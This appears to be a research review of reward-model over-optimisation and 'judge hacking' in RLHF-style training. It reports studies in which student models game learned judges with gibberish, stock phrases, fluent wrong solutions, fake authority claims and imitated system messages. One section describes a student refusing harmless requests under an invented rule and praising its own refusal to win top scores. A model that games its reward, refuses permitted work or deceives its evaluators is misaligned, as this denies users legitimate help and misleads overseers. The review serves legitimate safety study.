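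The researchers then optimized against each judge, using either best-of-*n* or PPO, and scored the results with the gold judge. Most PPO runs used no KL penalty. Each judge's own score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

Two formulas fitted the gold scores well. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and let *R* be the gain in gold score over the untrained student. Then

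best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*),

where α and β are constants that researchers fit separately for each method and judge. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of a KL penalty.) Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly the judge's errors pull it down later.

The earlier example helps explain the square root in *d*. The largest of *n* standard normal draws averages at most √(2 ln *n*), and the average is close to this bound when *n* is large. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is close to ln *n*, so the average best score grows roughly in proportion to *d*.

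Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at

*d* = α/(2β), where *R* = α²/(4β).

The whole gain has disappeared by *d* = α/β, at twice the distance, or four times the KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln *d* − β. It is zero at

*d* = e^(α/β − 1), where *R* = β*d*.

In this case the gain disappears at e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times the distance and 7.4 times the KL divergence.

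The exponential makes the second peak very sensitive to the judge. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality peaks at *d* = 4.5, or 20 nats. With β = 0.3, it peaks at *d* = 10.3, or 106 nats. A modest improvement in the judge could therefore allow much more training, but a similar error in estimating β would put the predicted peak far from the true one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later ran an experiment up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

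Larger judges gave better results. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for judges of every size, while β fell smoothly as judge size increased. Training on more labelled comparisons also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

The 6-billion-parameter student started out better than the smaller one and had less to gain, but its quality peaked at about the same KL divergence, and the gap between its score and its gold score was about the same. The researchers tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger students.

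Results vary a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. When the student was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the judge's top choice from 10 answers was "A sponge". Its top choice from 100 was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which the judge rated much higher than "A sponge" and the gold judge rated much lower. Its top choice from 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold judge rated that answer even higher than "A sponge". So the gold judge also makes mistakes, and an experiment like this can't detect any that the judge has learned from it.

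Later work found the same pattern in direct alignment methods, which train a student on preference labels without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward comes from a learned model. That seems right if training continues indefinitely, but developers can stop training, so it still matters a great deal when quality peaks.

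### What more labels buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and *K* is the KL divergence that the student is allowed, the best achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to

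√min(ln *M*, *K*).

The rule comes from two separate limits. If the quality of possible responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a student that stays within *K* nats of its base model can gain at most σ√(2*K*), even with a perfect judge. Best-of-100 with a perfect judge comes close, gaining 2.51σ against a maximum of 2.69σ.

The number of labels sets the other limit. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* different responses, and in this theory they give no information about any others. The judge can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2*M*, for a gain of at most about σ√(2 ln 2*M*). The lower of the two limits determines the result.

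So labels bring rapidly diminishing returns. Lee and colleagues' summariser used about 92,000 comparisons, which would cost about $5,500 at their estimate of 6 cents per AI label. Ten times as many would cost $55,000 but raise √(ln *M*) by less than 10%. Doubling the gain from *M* comparisons would take *M*⁴, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion.

In theory, more labels also help only if the student is allowed to move further from its base model, with the allowed divergence growing in step with ln *M*. Each tenfold increase in labels justifies about 2.3 more nats. If a developer keeps the student within 5 nats, *K* is the smaller limit once *M* passes a few hundred, and extra comparisons shouldn't help. In practice, extra comparisons might still make the judge more accurate on the responses the student writes.

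Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, which labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used the labels to train judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each judge, they found the amount of selection that gave the highest gold score on new prompts. With the smallest judge and noiseless labels, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M* itself.

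A curve based on plain ln *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, and did slightly better when the labels for the smallest judge were noisy. So the experiment is strong evidence for steep diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root. The researchers also used best-of-*n* and a second method that reweights a fixed set of responses, rather than training any students. They list tests with real training and human labels as future work.

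The theory has a further weakness for a student that starts from random weights. Learning to write one fixed ten-token string moves such a student about 108 nats. Taken literally, the rule would require e¹⁰⁸ comparisons to justify that distance, or about 10⁴⁷, which is the number of possible ten-token strings. This number is absurdly large because the theory assumes that the quality of one response carries no information about the quality of another. A real reward model can learn from a few thousand examples that English words in a sensible order are better than noise. The theory doesn't describe how far such lessons remain reliable as the student moves away from the labelled texts.

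### How quickly and how far a judge fails

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, over-optimisation depended on the size of the judge but hardly on the size of the student. Those results leave open whether the judge's own ability matters or its lead over the student. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training two students against various judges on grade-school maths problems. The judges assessed correctness rather than coherence.

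The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of the test problems before training. Eight language models served as judges, making 12 student–judge pairs. Each judge was given the problem and the student's solution but not the right answer, then asked if the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". Training used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty.

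In the table, the judge's accuracy is its AUC before training. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so a perfect judge has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Depth is the increase in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, divided by the largest possible increase. If the judge accepted 20% of wrong answers before training and 60% late in training, the depth would be 40/80, or 0.5.

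| Judge | Student | Judge's AUC | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct, start → step 150 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
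| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | not recorded | 61% → 47% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 0.97 |

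Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. No pair's average accuracy ever rose more than 4 percentage points above its starting value during training. Gao and colleagues' students, by contrast, improved before they got worse.

To test whether the judges were the problem, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger student's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so a better reward did help that student. The smaller student gained 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Its failure to improve under the judges may therefore be due to the short training run or its own limits. Those causes don't explain its falls to 9% and 2%, since training on true answers left its accuracy at about 32%.

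The accuracy figures are for each student's most probable answer. Accuracy on randomly sampled answers did rise early in nearly all the pairs, for instance by 23 points for the larger student with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. In the four such pairs that Wang examined, the rise came mostly from the students sampling their most probable answer more often. Similarly, Yue and Vance's students had learned to do in one attempt what they could already do by voting over many attempts.

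More accurate judges were generally fooled less deeply. The correlation between a judge's initial AUC and the depth was −0.69. Within each family of models, the larger judge was fooled less, but size predicted depth poorly across families. With the smaller student, the depth was 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.85 for the OLMo judge of the same size.

Wang also chose two comparisons in advance to test whether the judge's lead over the student determines how long the student takes to fool it. In one, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small student than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the large one. The small student reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner than the large one, when it should have taken at least as long if the lead determined the time. The other comparison was also evidence against this.

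Twelve pairs are too few to settle the question. The correlation between depth and the judge's lead was weaker, at −0.30, but the uncertainty interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. For speed, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. The pairs also share judges and students, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent experiments would. Each pair had only two to four training runs, and all used the same task and judging prompt.

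The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than their students. Only one judge was smaller than its student, and it solved the problems about as well as the student did. Evidence about such judges will matter more if students become stronger than the models that judge them. It seems reasonable to expect a more accurate judge of coherence to be harder to fool, but how much harder is unknown.

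### Old errors and new ones

The judges in Wang's study had weaknesses from the start. Each judge accepted between 16% and 56% of the untrained student's wrong answers when its threshold was set to accept 80% of right ones. The judges' weights stayed fixed during training, while the students came to write more of the wrong answers that their judges already accepted, mostly fluent solutions with a mistaken step.

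Developers can look for errors like these before training begins by collecting the untrained student's outputs, having people or a better judge rate them, and checking which bad ones the judge scores highly. In a blind test on three new judges, Wang found that their initial AUC correctly ranked them by how badly they would be fooled, although a random ranking would be correct one time in six. A coherence judge could be tested in the same way on contradictory stories. The Qwen model that rated de Langis and colleagues' contradictory stories at 6.61 out of 7 would have failed this test.

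Gao and colleagues suspected that a different kind of error caused the fall in quality in their experiment. If score and quality are jointly normal, expected quality changes linearly with the score. Selecting for higher scores would then keep improving the text, as long as the judge was better than chance on ordinary text. Since quality fell, the relationship between score and quality must have changed at high scores.

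The researchers thought the main reason was that selection had moved the student's outputs away from the judge's training texts. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the judge learns to reward length. That works until the student writes answers longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer helps. The explanation also fits their finding that β fell as judges got larger, if larger judges generalise better. But they inferred it from the shape of the curves and didn't test it separately. Heavy-tailed errors on ordinary text could also make quality fall.

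A coherence judge could fail in the same way. In human writing, words like "therefore" and "however" usually mark a real connection between sentences, so a reward model might learn to reward them. Hardly any human text uses one in every sentence, so the training data wouldn't show that this is bad. A developer who checked the judge on the untrained student's stories would find nothing wrong, because the error appears only after training has produced text that exploits it.

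The two kinds of error are harder to separate when the student starts from random weights, because its first outputs are unlike anything in an ordinary set of labelled texts. If the teacher labels a large collection of gibberish, that will prepare the reward model for the start of the run, but the student's writing will then change into broken phrases and later into something closer to sentences. At each stage, the student could be writing kinds of text that the reward model has never scored.

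## What students produce when they exploit a judge

Students sometimes exploit a judge with gibberish, as the LessWrong commenter expected jco's student to do to the teacher, but they also use readable text. Their exploits differ in the mistake the judge makes. Some texts are so unlike the judge's training data that their scores mean very little. Some have a surface feature, such as length or a stock phrase, that the judge rewards regardless of quality. Others read well but contain an error that the judge misses, and a few address the judge directly, for example by telling it that the answer is excellent. One text can combine several of these exploits.

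### Text unlike the judge's training data

The clearest case of high-scoring gibberish comes from a deliberate attack described in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026). Zhang, Huo and colleagues trained students against reward models that judged general quality. The main reward model they attacked had 8 billion parameters and had come first on RewardBench 2, the test by Malik and colleagues.

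A pretrained student normally writes ordinary language, so the researchers scrambled its output. Before the reward model scored each response, they used a random rule to replace each token with another, as in a substitution cipher. The rule stayed fixed during training, which used GRPO to make the student's high-scoring choices more probable, with no KL penalty.

| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
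|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Scrambled responses before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled responses after training | 43.78 | 100% |

One prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The trained student's output was a jumble of programming terms, punctuation and scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

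The reward model overrated particular patterns that the student had found in training. Random tokens scored badly, so it didn't overrate everything unfamiliar. A second version of the attack scrambled the text by reading the student's token numbers against another model's token list. There, the high score also depended on length. The first 1,792 tokens of a response scored only about 7 on average, but the full 2,048 averaged more than 30. jco's plan to start with very short strings might therefore keep the student from finding some exploits. But the researchers trained the student on scores for complete responses and never searched for short exploits.

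A reward model can overrate even short strings. *Limitation Learning* (2025) describes a small dialogue model that learned from a reward network. When the researchers fed that network random five-token strings, it gave high rewards to a few nonsensical ones, even though no model had been trained to find them.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a student to find poor answers that reward models scored highly. It succeeded even against Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters. The student had to write natural language, so its exploits stayed readable.

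The researchers in these experiments were attacking or probing the judge, but students can also collapse when the developer is trying to improve them. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen describes trying, between November 2019 and January 2020, to make GPT-2 write better folk tunes in a text notation. Gwern listened to pairs of tunes and picked the better one, producing about 7,400 ratings in more than 40 hours. Gwern trained a reward model on these ratings and used PPO to train the student on the reward model's scores. Over some 23 rounds, training repeatedly ended with the student writing tunes that looped one note or one short figure until they reached the length limit.

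Gwern had expected a reward model to detect repetition easily. Gwern compiled a list of repetitive snippets and automatically marked any tune that contained one as the loser. These and other automatic ratings brought the total to about 25,500, but the collapses continued. The reward model had many examples of repetition by then, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the collapses. Gwern suspected that there were too few human ratings, and that the automatic ones might have taught the reward model about broken notation instead of musical quality.

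With a stronger KL penalty, the student still collapsed, but abruptly and after a long stable period. Gwern finally stopped one run before it collapsed and compared its tunes blind with tunes from the model before reinforcement learning. The trained student won 93 of 210 comparisons, so three months of work had produced no improvement.

### Length, stock phrases and checklists

OpenAI's early work on summaries produced an exploit that was bizarre but still readable. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) built a reward model from human judgements of the overall quality of summaries of Reddit posts, and trained a range of students on it with weaker and weaker KL penalties. As the penalties weakened, people liked the summaries better at first, then less, until they tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

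One student had moved about 250 nats from its starting point and wrote nearly the same summary for every post. Whether the post was about gymnastics or a broken fridge, the summary usually contained an accusation of stubbornness, a complaint about two kinds of harm, the same misspellings, swearing and a plea for help. It also included details from the post, so a reader could still get the gist.

These summaries were long, and the team's reward models had a known bias towards length. When people edited summaries to improve them and made them shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the same model preferred the correct version 97.2% of the time. So a reward model can be sensitive to meaning on ordinary text and still give high scores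 to a formula. Mayer Martins and colleagues' less pretrained story writers also relied on length as a shortcut.

More recent students show milder versions of the same habit. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used GPT-4o to look for signs of exploitation in its students' responses. The Llama students used formulaic openings and closing offers of further help, but rarely produced odd tokens. The smallest Qwen student, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly every response with the same expression of regret. Many of those responses were truthful, which suggests that the formula earned a reward regardless of what followed it.

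A judge may also reward its own preferred vocabulary. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system in which one language model checked contracts while another repeatedly rewrote the checker's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. A judge compared the checker's explanations with human reviewers' explanations and gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. It had failed a correct explanation because an expected phrase was missing. The new instructions made the checker start every explanation with a fixed preamble full of these terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the checker was no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

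Wahi's system shows that selecting instructions by their score can be enough to produce an exploit. No model's weights changed, so this was not reinforcement learning.

When a judge uses a checklist, a student may do best by writing very little. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) reports a student that learned to write scientific abstracts with specified features, such as a field of research and a type of experiment. One of its outputs was a very short summary that mentioned or implied every feature and scored 8 out of 8, although it had none of the detail of a real abstract. A student could exploit a coherence checklist in the same way, because a one-sentence story has no earlier event to contradict and no change of subject to explain.

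### Fluent text with a hidden error

Wang's maths students mostly exploited their judges by writing fluent solutions with a mistaken step. These solutions may closely resemble the judge's training data, and a hurried reader might accept them too.

A judge sometimes praises a flaw instead of overlooking it. Wahi also used a language model to rate the quality of computer code from 1 to 5. One program contained passwords in plain view and silently discarded every error message. The judge gave it 4 and praised the way it handled errors. Another program kept claiming memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash it. The judge also gave that one 4, mentioning its tidy conventions, but a human expert gave it 1. Nobody had trained a student to write these programs, so they show only weaknesses that a student could learn to exploit.

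For coherence, the obvious hidden error is a contradiction between distant passages, which one of de Langis and colleagues' judges hardly penalised. If consistent and contradictory stories get the same score, training doesn't push the student towards contradictions. But consistent stories are harder to write, particularly long ones, so the student could gain by making each passage smooth and vivid at the expense of consistency. In maths the incentive is more direct, because a student that can't solve a problem still earns a reward if the judge accepts its wrong solution.

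### Text that addresses the judge

When the judge is a language model, the student's text can include claims about how good the text is or instructions on how to grade it. The top-scoring story in *Once Upon a Time* mostly described what a good story it was, apparently by chance. A much larger experiment shows a student learning to do this consistently.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed nearly the same steps as jco's proposal, but they used pretrained students and trained them for general quality instead of coherence. Their teacher was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, mainly on how precisely they followed the user's instruction. They also instructed it to treat any text crafted to win a high score as very poor, because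 students in a preliminary experiment had written such text.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce these scores. The non-reasoning judges (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) gave a score immediately. The reasoning judges (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) first learned to imitate the teacher's written reasoning, and further training then rewarded them for accurate scores.

The students were three chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. They were trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, mostly without a KL penalty. The longest runs took about 120 hours, and runs with a reasoning judge used half the computers only to score responses. The teacher was also the gold judge and scored the students' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

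Every student of a non-reasoning judge exploited it. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their judge, while the teacher's scores for them fell. With a larger judge, the teacher's scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the largest. The Llama student with the 14-billion-parameter judge exploited it at all four strengths of KL penalty the researchers tried.

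With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the teacher's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Anyone who saw only these scores would have thought the method had worked.

After 1,100 steps, the Llama student of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was refusing harmless requests. When a user asked for a short essay on habits that lead to success, the student replied that the platform's rules forbade it to write essays. It marked its response as finished, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a rule banning what the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 responses and found the same strategy throughout. In its written reasoning about the essay refusal, the teacher treated the invented rule as real, concluded that the response contained nothing adversarial, and gave it a score of 9.

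A judge of coherence might be right to give a plain refusal a high score, since a refusal can be easy to follow. The rest of the strategy would still be a problem, because a student could attach a note to a muddled story saying that its structure was clear and the confusion was deliberate, and a judge might believe it.

### Why the reasoning judges' students fooled the teacher

The reasoning judges weren't simply better at predicting the teacher's scores. The table shows their agreement with the teacher on held-out responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

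| Judge | Agreement with the teacher | Teacher's scores for the students |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking criteria from the teacher | 0.897 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning not copied from the teacher | 0.851 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning not copied from the teacher | 0.860 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the teacher | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the teacher | 0.893 | Kept rising |

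The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the teacher more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but students trained with the larger judge ended up with low scores from the teacher. A developer who chose between the judges by held-out agreement would not have seen this difference between their students.

Judges seem to have needed to learn from the teacher's reasoning, and from long examples of it. The best 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per response. The teacher gave lower scores to students trained with versions of the judge that had learned from shorter reasoning, averaging about 200 or 40 tokens. The judge's size also mattered, because students of the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge got worse late in training, though less than students of the non-reasoning judge of that size.

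A likely explanation is that a judge which imitates the teacher's reasoning also learns the teacher's mistakes, so a student that exploits the judge can exploit the teacher in the same way. The non-reasoning judges presumably made more mistakes that the teacher didn't share, so the teacher's scores revealed which students had exploited them. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the results and the teacher's reasoning about the invented rule.

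### Using a second judge as a check

The exploit also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Liu and colleagues tested the Llama student on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. The student scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 85.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. It scored lower on difficult technical requests, at 39.1%, and the two Qwen students didn't match its results.

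Another Llama student was trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on technical requests. In its responses, the student added requirements to the user's request and met them, while the rival's response didn't. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own.

If a second judge's scores fall while the first judge's scores rise, the student is very probably exploiting the first judge. This is how the researchers detected exploitation by every student trained with a non-reasoning judge. But if both scores rise, the student may have improved or may have found a mistake that the judges share. A second judge that normally rejects 90% of bad responses may reject a smaller share of exploits, because training has selected them for fooling a similar judge.

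A second judge therefore adds more when its mistakes differ more from the first judge's. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, which may be one reason the same strategy worked on both. Changing a judge's prompt may not change its mistakes enough. The researchers rewrote the teacher's instructions several times, once specifically to target this strategy, and the teacher still failed to detect it. Both models date from 2025, and newer judges may well recognise the strategy. The researchers recognised it as soon as they read the responses, so having people read a small sample can reveal what two strong judges miss.

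### Predicting which exploit comes first

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a student usually exploits only one or two of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which weaknesses a student would exploit first. Their judges assessed whether answers to maths problems were correct and, unlike Wang's, were mostly given the correct answer. They could still accept answers that contained no maths, such as a single punctuation mark or a bare claim that the answer was right.

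Training can reinforce an exploit only if the student writes it and the judge accepts it. The researchers therefore multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure. With 256 responses per training step,

expected rewards per step = 256 × (share of responses that use the exploit) × (share of those that the judge accepts).

They listed 14 types of exploit and measured both rates before training. Only 19 of the 174,760 responses sampled from the student, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, matched one of the types. To see any exploitation within 300 steps, the researchers first trained the student on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. They varied how often each type appeared across three versions of the student, so that a type could be common in one and rare in another.

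The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. A type counted as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there for two tests in a row. This exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and the first type the student exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that type in 6 of the 12 runs, and the student's rate of use alone identified it in 2.

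In six more runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two types of exploit, chosen so that one of the two rates alone would give the wrong prediction. They recorded their predictions before training and were right all six times. Two of these runs, with the same judge, show how the calculation works:

| Run | Type of exploit | Student's use | Judge's acceptance | Expected rewards per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
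| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Exploited from step 60 |
| A | Unsupported claim to be correct | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Not exploited |
| B | Unsupported claim to be correct | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Exploited from step 60 |
| B | Imitation of a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Not exploited |

Exposure also predicted the timing. Across the main runs, doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

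In some runs, a second exploit that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first. Once most responses in a group use the first exploit, the group's average score is close to what that exploit earns, so only a type of response that the judge accepts more often gets a positive advantage on average.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the student had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On these problems, an exploit that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded response in its group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. The same would apply to a weak writer that rarely produces a coherent story.

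The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers didn't help predict exploits. Wang had found that more accurate judges were fooled less deeply, but Lyu and colleagues' judges had similar accuracies, between 93% and 99%. Their important mistakes were on strange answers that an ordinary test doesn't contain.

The method can rank only exploits that someone has thought of, and the researchers had to plant them. In the three runs where they planted none, the student exploited nothing within 300 steps. They tested only one small student, and only on maths. Some newer judges also rarely accept these particular exploits. Qwen3.8-27B, a model from 2026, accepted only two of the 14 types, and neither on more than 1.5% of problems.

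Exploits would be much harder to find with a coherence judge, because an overused connecting word is less conspicuous than a maths answer that contains no maths.

### The gibberish prediction

The commenter on *Planning in LLMs* predicted that the student would collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs and that these would be gibberish. There is strong evidence of collapse in several kinds of student. Stiennon and colleagues' student repeated one formula, Gwern's repeated single notes, and Liu and colleagues' Llama student repeatedly refused requests.

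Whether the exploit is gibberish depends largely on where the student starts. A pretrained student almost never writes gibberish, so training has little chance to reinforce it, even if the judge would accept it. This helps explain why pretrained students have mostly learned readable exploits, such as stock openings, false solutions and unjustified refusals. But Gwern's student collapsed into meaningless repetition under a small reward model, and Lyu and colleagues' student could learn to answer with a punctuation mark after they had planted that answer.

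A student with random weights starts by writing gibberish. The cipher experiment by Zhang, Huo and colleagues comes closest to this. Their student was pretrained, but for ordinary English to come out of the cipher, it would have had to write scrambled text that its pretraining made extremely improbable. Even before training, 1.1% of its scrambled responses, or about six in a batch of 512, outscored GPT-5's answers. With training, the student wrote higher-scoring gibberish and never moved towards English. This supports the commenter, at least for a student that starts with gibberish and a reward model that has learned mainly from ordinary responses.

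jco's student would differ in two ways. The cipher kept many regularities of the original language, because it always replaced a given token with the same one, and the output of a network with random weights has no such regularities. jco's reward model would also have learned from the teacher's rankings of gibberish, which might remove some of these errors or add new ones.

The least pretrained student in *Once Upon a Time* failed differently. Its scores stayed near zero, so it evidently never found a kind of gibberish that the judge rated highly and that it could learn to repeat. jco's student could also stall if a prompted judge gives all its output the lowest score. It could instead learn high-scoring gibberish from a reward model that makes fine but inaccurate distinctions between its outputs.

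## Keeping the student close to a base model

jco's one-sentence defence relies mainly on the KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the student moves away from the base model. The penalty is good at preventing gibberish but much weaker against the readable exploits that pretrained students usually learn.

### The objective and its solution

With a KL penalty, training tries to maximise

*J* = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

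where *r*(*y*) is the judge's score for output *y*, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the student and the base model give to it. The sum is the student's average score. The weight β sets the exchange rate between score and distance. At β = 0.5, moving one nat further away is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by more than half a point.

A short argument gives the policy that maximises *J*. Giving output *y* slightly more probability changes *J*, per unit of probability added, by

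*r*(*y*) − β ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] − β.

If this quantity differed between two outputs, shifting probability towards the one with the larger value would raise *J*. At the maximum it must therefore be the same for every output, and solving for π(*y*) gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The ideal student multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the judge's score. A very large β keeps all the factors close to 1, so the student hardly changes, while a tiny β puts nearly all the probability on whatever the judge scores highest.

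### How an exploit takes over

Suppose the base model responds to a prompt with a good story 30% of the time and a dull one 70% of the time, and that the judge scores them 8 and 6. Once in a billion times, it writes a piece of gibberish that the judge scores 10. The formula gives these probabilities for the trained student:

| β | Good story | Dull story | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 24% | 0.000002% |
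| 0.2 | 99.98% | 0.01% | 0.007% |
| 0.1 | 38% | almost 0% | 62% |
| 0.05 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The gibberish becomes more likely than the good story when its score is higher by more than β × ln(0.3/10⁻⁹), or 19.5β. Its lead here is 2 points, so this happens once β falls below about 0.10. The change is abrupt. At β = 0.2 the student writes gibberish less than once in ten thousand times, so a developer who tested it there would have little warning that gibberish overtakes the good story by β = 0.1.

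The exploit could instead be fluent rather than gibberish, such as a pleasant story containing a contradiction that the judge misses. If the base model writes this story 1% of the time and the dull story 69% of the time, the exploit already takes about 16% of the student's probability at β = 1, and nearly all of it at β = 0.1.

The divergence is also a poor way to detect this kind of exploit. The student that writes gibberish 62% of the time is 12.6 nats from the base model, but the one that writes the fluent exploit 16% of the time is only 0.7 nats away. The student in the top row of the table, which has learned nothing bad, is 0.4 nats away.

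### Computing the penalty token by token

Nobody can add up a sum over all possible outputs, so programmers estimate the divergence from the outputs that the student samples. A frozen copy of the base model processes each one and gives its own probability for every token. Because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the logarithms simply add up:

ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] = sum over tokens of ln(student's probability / base model's probability).

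Suppose the student gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and the base model gave them 0.25, 0.4 and 0.3. The natural logs of the student-to-base probability ratios are 0.69, 0 and 1.10, which add up to 1.79. At β = 0.1, the deduction is 0.18 points.

A single sample can give a misleading estimate of the divergence. The student in the kettle example writes "boiling" and "purple" equally often, while the base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A sample of "boiling" gives −0.59, which would count as a bonus, and a sample of "purple" gives 1.61. The true divergence is the average of the two, 0.51.

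Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, reduced this noise by comparing the two models' probabilities for every token on the list at each position. In the kettle example, that gives 0.51 straight away. The full comparison adds almost no computation, because both models calculate these probabilities anyway.

### Melodies, molecules and happy endings

Researchers used KL penalties for text-like sequences before anyone trained large language models on human preferences. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) pretrained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. They then trained it by reinforcement learning to follow rules of music theory, such as staying in key, while penalising it for moving away from the pretrained network. They wrote the rules by hand, so there was no learned judge to exploit.

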